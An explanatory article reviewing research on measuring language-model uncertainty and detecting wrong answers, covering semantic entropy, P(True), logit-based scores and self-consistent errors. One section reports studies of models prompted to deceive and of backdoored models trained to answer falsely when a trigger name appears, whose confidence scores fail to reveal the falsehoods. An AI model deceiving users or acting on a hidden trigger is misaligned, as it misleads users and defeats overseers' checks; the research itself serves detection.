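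Letter bias is most likely to tilt a model's probabilities when the model is unsure of the answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) splits the bias into two factors. The first is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options, and the second is how unevenly the model picks letters on those questions. If the choice changes on 40% of questions and the letter rates on them have a spread of 10 points, the overall spread is 4 points. Across 41 model versions and 12 tests, the first factor varied with accuracy and the uncertainty of the output, while the second varied with the model's preference for certain letters. Letter bias can therefore hide kingstnap's flat distributions, which are expected when a model is unsure.

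### The probability of a written answer

For free text, the simplest measure is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. Researchers usually add up the logarithms instead:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and y the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France can give three answers: "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "The capital is Paris" with 40% and "Lyon" with 10%. The sequence probability of the greedy answer, "Paris", is 50%, although the model puts 90% on answers that mean Paris.

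Longer answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. Length normalization corrects for this by dividing the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens, which gives the typical probability per token. If "The capital is Paris" has four tokens and a probability of 40%, its normalized probability is the fourth root of 0.40, or about 80%, while "Paris" stays at 50%. The longer answer then scores higher even though the model is less likely to write it.

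Length normalization can also shrink real differences between options. If two four-token options have sequence probabilities of 40% and 10%, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 80% and 20%, but normalizing for length first gives 59% and 41%. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) scored the full text of multiple-choice options both ways. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the top option's probability had an AUROC of 0.75 without normalization and 0.56 with it, which is barely better than guessing. The two scores don't cover identical answers, because the methods sometimes pick different options.

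First-token confidence is calculated from the token probabilities at a single step of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, generate one greedy answer and find its first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that step, rescale their probabilities to sum to 100% and compute the entropy H. The confidence is 1 − H / log 100, so it is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The method assumes that the first token often determines a short factual answer. For example, a model that has written "Par" is unlikely to answer "Lyon".

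In the Paris example, the greedy answer starts with "Paris", but "The" has a 40% probability at the same step. The entropy there is 1.36 bits, and the first-token confidence is 0.80. Most of this uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is meant to remove doubt about phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues later used it to detect confabulations. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, the researcher groups sampled answers, typically ten, by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if a separate language model finds that each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" imply each other as replies to the question. "A French city" follows from "Paris" but not the other way round, so it would get a group of its own. The semantic entropy is then

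SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ),

where p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group k. The three wordings in the Paris example have an entropy of 1.36 bits, but the two meanings, with 90% and 10%, have only 0.47 bits. So about two-thirds of the entropy came from wording.

Multiple-choice answers don't need the grouping step because each letter already has one meaning. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) point out that the entropy of the sampled letters therefore equals the semantic entropy. They drew five answers per question from four GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 models. On 50 MMLU questions, the entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.66. Five samples give only a coarse estimate of entropy. Even if one letter has a probability of 93%, all five samples match it only about 70% of the time, so questions with the same underlying probabilities can have an estimated entropy of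 zero or well above zero.

A small sample can miss an answer. In the Paris example, ten samples contain no "Lyon" 35% of the time, and the measured entropy is then zero instead of 0.47. Across many questions, such misses may not affect ranking much. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that the AUROC of several semantic measures for a Llama model hardly changed between 5 and 25 samples, while calibration improved up to about ten.

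The sampling temperature has a larger effect. If "Paris" and "Lyon" are single tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 98.8% and 1.2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. The chance that all ten samples say "Paris" is 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 35% at 1 and 6% at 2. At very low temperatures, almost every question would have zero entropy, and *Generating with Confidence* (2023) predicts that measures based on sampling will not work there at all. At very high temperatures, unlikely answers appear even for facts the model has learned well.

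The best sampling temperature differed between experiments. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar got their best results at 0.5 on two sets of questions. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.70 at 1 and 0.77 at 1.4. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested models that write commands for other software. Compared with a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.5 lowered the AUROC by up to 0.09 and sampling at 1.5 raised it by up to 0.04, but raising the temperature further undid the gain.

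The best temperature can depend on the type of question. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, trained classifiers that combine semantic and token-based measures. When the temperature was raised from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several facts. An AUROC for semantic entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

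*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes that a system could measure uncertainty with samples drawn at a high temperature and still answer the user at a low one. In the paper's tests, most uncertainty measures worked best at a temperature near 1.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Kadavath and colleagues measure how a model judges its own answer by the probability it gives to "True", called P(True). Phalod computes this by adding up the next-token probabilities of common variants, such as "True" and "TRUE", doing the same for "False", and dividing the total for true by the sum of both totals. If the true variants have 30% and the false ones 10%, P(True) is 75%. Other tokens, which have the remaining 60%, are left out, as they are with option letters.

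P(True) worked well in some of Phalod's tests and badly in others. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the unnormalized option probability. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions, P(True) scored 0.67 and the option probability 0.74. For TinyLlama-1.1B on TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36, so the model usually gave its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. Rewording the prompt raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

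Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, combine this idea with semantic grouping. They sample several answers, merge those that mean the same, and turn the groups into a new multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as the last option. The confidence is the probability of the greedy answer's letter. Without merging, two letters with the same meaning would split the probability. Skipping this step lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA from 0.94 to 0.87. Sampling only supplies the options, so its temperature matters little. Changing it between 0.25 and 1 never moved any model's AUROC by more than 0.017. Reversing the order of the options changed the AUROC by up to 0.024, so a little of the letter problem remains.

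### Which measures find the wrong answers?

In May 2026, Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered the same 2,000 short factual questions, 1,000 from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. For comparison, they drew ten more answers per question at temperature 0.7 and measured semantic agreement, the share of those answers that meant the same as the greedy one.

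First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, and semantic agreement had 0.793. The gap was larger on PopQA (0.875 against 0.839) than on TriviaQA (0.764 against 0.748). The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six model and dataset combinations, so the two measures are roughly equal. But first-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven, and no second model to compare meanings. Adding semantic agreement to it raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that first-token confidence already captures most of the information in the ten extra answers. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number was worse, at 0.700.

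This supports the weaker version of kingstnap's claim for short factual questions. When a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer has the flatter first-token distribution in about 82% of pairs on average. The measure gets the other 18% wrong, and Gabriel and Wang do not expect it to catch falsehoods that the model gives a high probability.

Cao and colleagues compared their method with 13 others on seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the AUROC, they report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. They rescaled semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 for this score. The table gives averages over the seven models for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions (NQ), a harder set of factual questions.

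| Measure | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NQ | Brier score, TriviaQA | Brier score, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.129 | 0.217 |
| P(True) | 0.840 | 0.728 | 0.156 | 0.215 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.932 | 0.841 | 0.092 | 0.169 |

Semantic entropy beat sequence probability on NQ but lost to it on TriviaQA. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared the two methods on five older models and three datasets. Sequence probability did much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.715 against 0.618 for semantic entropy. However, the samples came from a search method designed to produce varied answers, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

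The task can matter more than the choice of uncertainty measure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranked 46 measures on four tasks with three small, older models. For the same model, the rankings on different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most measures were useful on short factual questions but much weaker at detecting answers that strayed from a document in the prompt. On that task, answer length predicted Llama 2 13B's errors better than any uncertainty measure, with an AUROC of 0.75.

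Results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues found that standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven tests, partly because the sampled answers often all had the same meaning even when they were wrong. A score based on how much the average token log-probability varied between samples did better, at 0.56 to 0.81. Sampled answers can also differ in meaning even when the model knows the answer, since some questions have several right answers.

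### Ranking well without being calibrated

Sequence probability can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers better than semantic entropy for all seven models, but its Brier score was worse for all seven. On NQ, its average Brier score was 0.316, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. One reason may be that probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, as with "Paris". If this happens to every right answer, right answers can still rank above wrong ones while their percentages are all too low.

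Phalod likewise found that P(True) sometimes gave a better ranking than the length-normalized option probability but a worse Brier score or ECE. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities before sampling, which mainly improved calibration.

Some uncertainty measures do not give the probability that an answer is right. To turn a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits or a first-token confidence of 0.80 into that probability, a developer has to collect questions with known answers and count how often the model is right at each score.

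Whether the probabilities need to be calibrated depends on how they are used. A developer who sends the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a human checker needs only a good ranking, but one who withholds every answer below 50% needs a calibrated probability for the answer's meaning. If "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" each had a probability of 45%, applying the 50% rule to each wording separately would withhold an answer with a total probability of 90%.

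## What besides ignorance spreads the probabilities out?

A model's distribution can be flat because many answers are right or because the model lacks a fact. If a user asks for any day of the year, a model that gives all 365 dates the same probability isn't missing a fact, because every date is a right answer. If the user asks for a stranger's birthday, the same model could give the same distribution, with the same 8.5 bits of entropy, because it doesn't know the date.

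A model's probabilities can spread out because the question or text allows several good continuations (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned something (epistemic uncertainty). More training could remove epistemic uncertainty but would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two with sentences about Swedish lakes. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland after giving "Finland" a probability of only 5%, the low probability is a warning, because only one country is right. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" after giving "lakes" 5%, the other 95% may be on words such as "landscapes" and "cities", which would be just as true.

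A single distribution can't show which kind of uncertainty produced it. A model that predicts a fair coin gives heads and tails 50% each, and a model that has never seen a certain yes-or-no fact may give "yes" and "no" 50% each. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Ahdritz and colleagues created this situation by training a small model, with about 100 million parameters, on invented questions with two possible answers. A marker in each question showed whether its answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. On new questions of both kinds, the model started at 50/50, which was the best it could do. Its predictions for the two kinds differed only after the researchers put hints about the answers into the prompt, which changed its predictions for the fixed questions but not for the random ones.

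How much this matters for kingstnap's claim depends on the question. Most trivia questions have one right answer, though it can be worded in different ways, so most of the spread that doesn't come from wording is epistemic. That may be why first-token confidence worked well on PopQA and TriviaQA. Grouping answers by meaning removes the spread over wordings but not the spread over several right answers. Almost every sentence of ordinary prose has places like the one before "lakes".

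### Comparing models and repeating answers

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two sources in ordinary text by comparing a small model with a larger one. If the small model's probabilities are spread out at a point where the large model's entropy is near zero, the next token was predictable and the small model lacked the knowledge to predict it. In a Wikipedia passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the most probable first names for his doctoral supervisor in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert". A Llama model with 30 billion parameters had a very different entropy there. (The supervisor was Max Born.)

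The comparison depends on what the larger model has learned. If neither model has learned a stranger's birthday, both distributions are flat, and the method would class the date as unpredictable, like a coin toss. The method also can't be used on the strongest model available, because there is no larger model to compare it with.

Their other method needs only one model. It relies on the pattern seen with the invented questions, where a hint changed the prediction only if there was a fixed answer to learn. Suppose the model has to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" and gives Sweden 40%, Norway 40% and Europe 20%. The researcher completes the sentence with each candidate in turn and puts the result in the prompt before the unfinished sentence. In Ahdritz and colleagues' illustration, adding the sentence with "Sweden" raises Sweden to 90%, and adding the one with "Norway" raises Norway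 to 90%. Either way, the entropy falls from about 1.5 bits to about 0.6. If the prompt instead puts "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" before the unfinished "Sweden has beautiful", a model should still give other nouns a good deal of probability, because the first sentence doesn't rule them out. The score is the lowest entropy that any of the repeated prompts produces, and a low score suggests that the original uncertainty was epistemic.

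On Wikipedia text, this score matched the labels from the larger Llama model with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for plain entropy, but it still made many errors. The method failed on the Pythia models, which tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt, whether or not the sentence has a single right ending. Ahdritz and colleagues also report that their classifiers missed too many cases on realistic text, where the two kinds of token are not equally common.

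### Evidence in the logits

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, look in the logits for information that the probabilities leave out. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, the most probable first token had a probability of only 0.377 and the entropy was 2.03, although the next candidates were the names of other presidents. When they asked where the evolution of the universe will ultimately lead, which physicists have not settled, the top token had a probability of 0.828 and the entropy was 0.68. A rule that withholds answers when the top token's probability is below 50% would block the president's name and allow the guess about the universe.

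Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to softmax, which keeps only the relative sizes of the options' logits. They describe one model that has seen a question three times in training, with the answers a, b and c, and another that has seen it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal shares. Both models would give each answer a probability of one third. Ma and colleagues argue that the second model's logits are higher, because evidence for each suitable token accumulates during training, and that softmax then discards the difference.

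Their measure, LogTokU, keeps the K highest logits at a step and calls them α₁ to α_K. Its epistemic part is

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1),

which falls as the logits rise. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 30 and 28, because softmax depends only on the differences. But EU is 2/40 = 0.050 for the first pair and 2/60 = 0.033 for the second, so the second pair counts as better supported.

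For the aleatoric part, LogTokU treats the same logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and computes the average entropy of those sets:

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)).

Here α₀ is the sum of the K logits, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. A high AU with a low EU is supposed to mean that the model has learned several good answers, as with the presidents. A low AU with a high EU is supposed to mean that one token stands out although the model has little knowledge, as with the universe. A token's unreliability is AU times EU, and an answer's score is the average unreliability of its least reliable tokens.

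Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and so doesn't change the training loss, which makes it unclear why the overall level of the logits should carry any information. Ma and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that training restrains the level in practice. They rewrite the loss as a sum of terms, one of which penalizes large logits. This reply is weak, because the terms still add up to the ordinary loss, which stays the same when all logits rise together. The level might still reflect how often similar text appeared in training, as a side effect of how training proceeds, but only experiments can show whether it does.

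The aleatoric part (AU) is also flawed, because it treats a clear preference as a nearly even choice. For logits of 20 and 18, the model's actual probabilities are 88% and 12%, but the Dirichlet distribution centers on 53% and 47%, the logits' shares of their sum.

LogTokU still did better than the alternatives in Ma and colleagues' experiments. On TruthfulQA, with six Llama models, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80, which was 2.4 to 7.5 points above plain entropy, the best alternative in every case. They also tested it on tweets that can express more than one emotion. The model named one emotion, and a rule based on LogTokU decided whether to add the second most probable one. This rule scored 1.6 to 11.4 points more than the best alternative, but the alternatives were poor. For instance, the rule based on probability added a second emotion when the top one had a high probability, which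 leaves little probability for the second.

These results show that the logits can help predict errors, at least in Llama models. They don't show that the logits help because they record how much the model has read on a subject. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the method to models whose logits are hidden by training a second model to imitate their answers and reading that model's logits.

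### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, also use information that softmax removes, but they compare two successive steps. Their measure is

ΔE = z(chosen token) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ at the next step),

where z is a logit. If the token "Rome" had a logit of 20 when the sampler picked it, and the logarithm of the sum at the next step is 22, ΔE is −2. Minut and colleagues interpret both numbers as the "energy" of the text up to and including "Rome". By the rules of probability the two should then be equal, but training never enforces this, and they call the difference spilled energy.

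The spill should be zero only under that interpretation. Adding 5 to every logit at the next step would change the spill by 5 without changing any probabilities, so even a model with perfect probabilities can have a nonzero spill. As with LogTokU, the evidence for the measure has to come from experiments.

Across nine datasets, spilled energy predicted the errors of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the raw logit of the chosen token. Its AUROC ranged from 0.93 on one version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, to 0.48 on film reviews, no better than guessing. The main comparison didn't include the token's probability or the entropy, so it doesn't show how much spilled energy adds to them.

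Minut and colleagues found that spilled energy also gives false alarms where many tokens would fit, such as on punctuation and words at the start of sentences. They avoid most of these by measuring only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome", which raised the average AUROC by about 24%. This works when someone can identify those tokens, but that is much harder in a long explanation, where any of a hundred words might be the false one.

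### Words, digits and pieces of words

The spread of the probabilities also depends on the kind of token that comes next. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this in five Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models that wrote out their reasoning on 258 hard mathematics and science questions. Each model answered each question 512 times. The table gives the average logarithm of the most probable token's probability and the corresponding typical probability.

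| Kind of token | Average log probability | Typical top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Words and pieces of words | −0.264 | 77% |
| Punctuation and formatting | −0.112 | 89% |
| Mathematical symbols | −0.078 | 93% |
| Digits | −0.022 | 98% |
| First piece of a two-piece word | −0.219 | 80% |
| Second piece of a two-piece word | −0.023 | 98% |

The first piece of a word largely determines which word the model writes, and the second only completes it, which explains the last two rows. After "Volks", for example, "wagen" is very likely. Digits may have high probabilities for a similar reason, since much of a calculation consists of copying numbers from earlier lines.

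These differences affect any confidence score that averages over an answer's tokens. Using the averages in the table, the typical top probability is 81% for an answer that is 80% words and 20% digits, and 93% for one that is 20% words and 80% digits, even if both are equally likely to be right. A long foreign name that takes four tokens also raises the average, because the last three are nearly certain once the first is chosen.

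Zhou and colleagues tried several corrections for token type, but none made the averages much better at finding errors. They measured certainty as the gap between the highest and twentieth-highest logits. Giving the four kinds of token equal weight changed the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question by between −0.008 and +0.023, depending on the model. Leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers raised it by 0.003 on average, and leaving out digits raised it by 0.008.

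The larger weakness was that certainty mostly reflected the question rather than the answer. When Zhou and colleagues compared two questions, the one that a model answered correctly more often also had the higher average certainty 74% of the time. When they compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the right one had the higher certainty only about 62% of the time. With the top probability instead of the logit gap, the second figure was 53%, barely better than chance. For long reasoning, then, a spread-out distribution is a fair sign that the question is hard for the model, but a much weaker sign that a particular answer is wrong.

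### Ignorance without a flat distribution

A model can also lack a fact and still have a peaked distribution, so a peak doesn't show that the model knows the answer. Its response to an unfamiliar question depends partly on the examples developers used to tune it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tuning teaches a model a "blind guess". If the model can't work out the answers to some of the tuning questions, it can still lower its loss by learning how the answers to such questions are usually distributed. It then uses that distribution to answer new questions that are unfamiliar.

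They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by the probability the base model gave to the correct letter, then tuned two copies of the model. In the first copy's tuning data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the second copy's, half were B and half were C. Both copies favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% on each letter, as in kingstnap's example, and the second copy's approached 50% on B and 50% on C. At those limits, the entropy is 2 bits for the first copy and 1 bit for the second, although neither can answer the question.

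A more one-sided set of examples can produce a fallback with almost no spread. Kang and colleagues also tuned models to judge whether a given answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the tuning data were correct, the models' judgments of unfamiliar answers moved toward "correct", even for false ones, and when all of them were false, the judgments moved toward "false". By the same logic, a model tuned on biographies might give extra probability to a common name or date for every obscure person. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai suggest that its fallback for dates was fairly spread out, at least for that prompt.

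The fallback answer can also be "I don't know". Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give that answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it did so more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another model on just as many "I don't know" answers, but didn't reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer about equally often whatever the question.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When abstaining scored 0, it learned to abstain. These experiments used a single model from 2023, but its copies differed only in their tuning examples or rewards, so the results are good evidence that tuning shapes the fallback.

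Repetition is a fallback that is even less likely to look uncertain. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding and asked models for lists of 25 facts when fewer existed. The models typically gave the correct items first, then invented some, and finally repeated earlier items word for word. Once a list starts to repeat, the next token is easy to predict from the text above it, so its probability can be very high even though the model has run out of facts. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that invented facts may hide uncertainty in the same way, because a model that has settled on a fallback may give the corresponding token a very high logit, but they did not measure this.

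When asked for lists of facts about people and things that don't exist, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15% of the list with invented facts, and larger ones filled over 30%. The smaller models more often repeated themselves instead. Neither group ever declined to answer, so users would have had to recognize the invented facts themselves.

### Likely text and true text

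The most likely text may be false even if the model has learned the truth. If a user tells a model to give a wrong answer about the capital of France, "Lyon" may become the most probable token because it follows the instruction, though the model still has everything it learned about Paris.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested how such instructions affect several measures of confidence. They prompted Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash for a correct answer or a false one, sometimes with instructions to make it sound honest or certain. They recorded the average probability of the tokens in each response and asked the models how likely their answer was to be correct.

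The instruction had no consistent effect on the token probabilities across models, but the reported likelihoods changed a lot. When the prompt asked for a plain falsehood, Qwen's average reported likelihood on a set of ethical dilemmas fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the three models and three datasets, deceptive answers that followed such instructions had average reported likelihoods of only 0.05 to 0.12. The models could thus usually identify the answer as false, even though they wrote it with no consistent drop in probability.

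This comparison somewhat favors the confidence reports. The token average covers the whole response, including the reasoning and the reports themselves, so it could hide a change in the few tokens that state the answer. Also, a model that has just followed an instruction to write something false can easily infer that the result is false. Asad and colleagues checked for this effect by showing the models their answers again without the instruction. The reported likelihoods rose on two of the datasets but stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.27.

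The reported likelihoods also failed when models had been trained to give false answers. Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, and correctly otherwise. A version of Qwen2.5-72B with this trigger reported an average likelihood of 0.87 for its false answers. Neither the reported likelihoods nor the token probabilities separated its false answers from its correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

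## When is a model wrong, sure and consistent?

The models with triggers gave confident false answers because researchers trained them to. Ordinary models also give some false answers with high confidence, and repeat them however often a user asks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, where they compare a model's greedy answer with 15 random samples at temperature 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer, the error is self-consistent. All other wrong greedy answers count as inconsistent.

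The low temperature makes it easier for all sixteen answers to match, so a match is weaker evidence that the model was nearly certain. Suppose a wrong answer is a single token with a probability of 60%, and eight alternatives have 5% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 95%, and all 15 samples match it 44% of the time. At a temperature of 1, that would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. Some self-consistent errors may therefore come from distributions that were fairly spread out before the sampler sharpened them.

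Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine tuned models, five Qwen2.5 and four Llama, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow. The self-consistent errors may differ between sizes, because a larger model may correct some and become consistently wrong about others.

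*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes answers drawn at a temperature of 1, which doesn't sharpen the distribution. Students in a university course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all results, so about seven in ten of these wrong answers were given at least 40 times out of 50. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was about as accurate on the same questions, just under half were.

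kingstnap's illustration, with 25% on each option, clearly doesn't describe most of GPT-4.1's errors on this test. If agreement were calibrated, no more than 20% of the answers with at least 80% agreement would be wrong. GPT-4.1 is a tuned model, though, and tuning often makes models overconfident. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for certain option positions. On AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's average agreement was only 46%, compared with 89% on GPQA.

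### Confidence scores and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from right answers. They used equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors, and paired each set with the same number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

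| Score | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

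The drop in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all the samples mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The drop for token probability is more informative, because the definition doesn't require a repeated error to have a probability as high as a right answer's. For Llama, right answers still tended to have somewhat higher probabilities than self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.46, so the probabilities didn't help distinguish the two.

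The sampler doesn't cause errors like these. They resemble the example in the reply to kingstnap, where a wrong answer had 93% of the probability. A confidence threshold would have to be above 93% to withhold that answer, and it would also withhold every right answer with a probability of 93% or less. When the AUROC is near 0.5, withholding the least confident answers removes hardly more errors than withholding the same number at random.

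### Errors on questions the model can answer

A confident error might simply mean that the model has learned a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked instead for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. They selected these errors in three steps:

1. They drew six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5, and kept the questions that the model consistently answered correctly.
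2. They asked the same questions after a short introduction that didn't change the right answer, and kept those where the greedy answer was now wrong.
3. They measured the model's certainty and kept the errors above a threshold.

In one of the two introductions, the user writes in a childlike tone about a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a hard test. Alice is the smarter of the two, and they only need half the answers right to pass. Alice will ask the questions, and Bob will try his best.

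The main tests used TriviaQA and Natural Questions with six Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, three base and three tuned. After strict filtering, the introductions had turned roughly 2 to 20% of the known questions into errors. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40% of the errors had certainty above that threshold. Even at the top of both ranges, confident errors would affect only about 8% of the known questions.

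An error could count as "certain" without having a high probability. For the base version of Mistral with the child's introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. In the tuned version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. One published error by base Gemma had a probability of only 0.31 but zero semantic entropy, perhaps because other wordings of the same answer had much of the remaining probability. The three published examples from tuned models had probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99, so the evidence for near-certain errors comes mainly from tuned models.

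Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were noise. They divided the number of questions that got a confident error under both introductions by the number that got one under either. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, this overlap was 36% by the probability measure, compared with 8% for random subsets of its errors. Across all six models and both datasets, it was 18 to 36%, compared with 3 to 13% for random subsets.

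This test is easy to pass, because any score that depends mostly on the question will pick out similar questions under both introductions. A harder test is to compare the confident errors with the model's least certain ones. The confident errors overlapped more than the least certain ones by 9 to 22 percentage points in the tuned models, but by only 3 to 10 points in the base models, so the result is again more convincing for tuned models.

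The researchers searched for introductions that cause errors, so the error rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The story about Alice and Bob is also weaker evidence because it prompts the model to answer as a mediocre student would. A wrong answer could then be the most likely text, as when a user asks for a false one. The child's introduction doesn't do this, yet it had similar effects, and so did a reworded version. Simhi and colleagues call such changes to a prompt seemingly trivial and realistic, which is a fair description of the child's request. The results for that request are enough to show that a model can be confidently wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

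The count is probably somewhat too high, because two of the six published examples are arguably correct. One model called the measure of the number of species in an area "species richness", but the expected answer was "biodiversity". Another said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake but not the original series. A clearer error was naming Miley Cyrus as the writer of "The Climb", which she performed but did not write.

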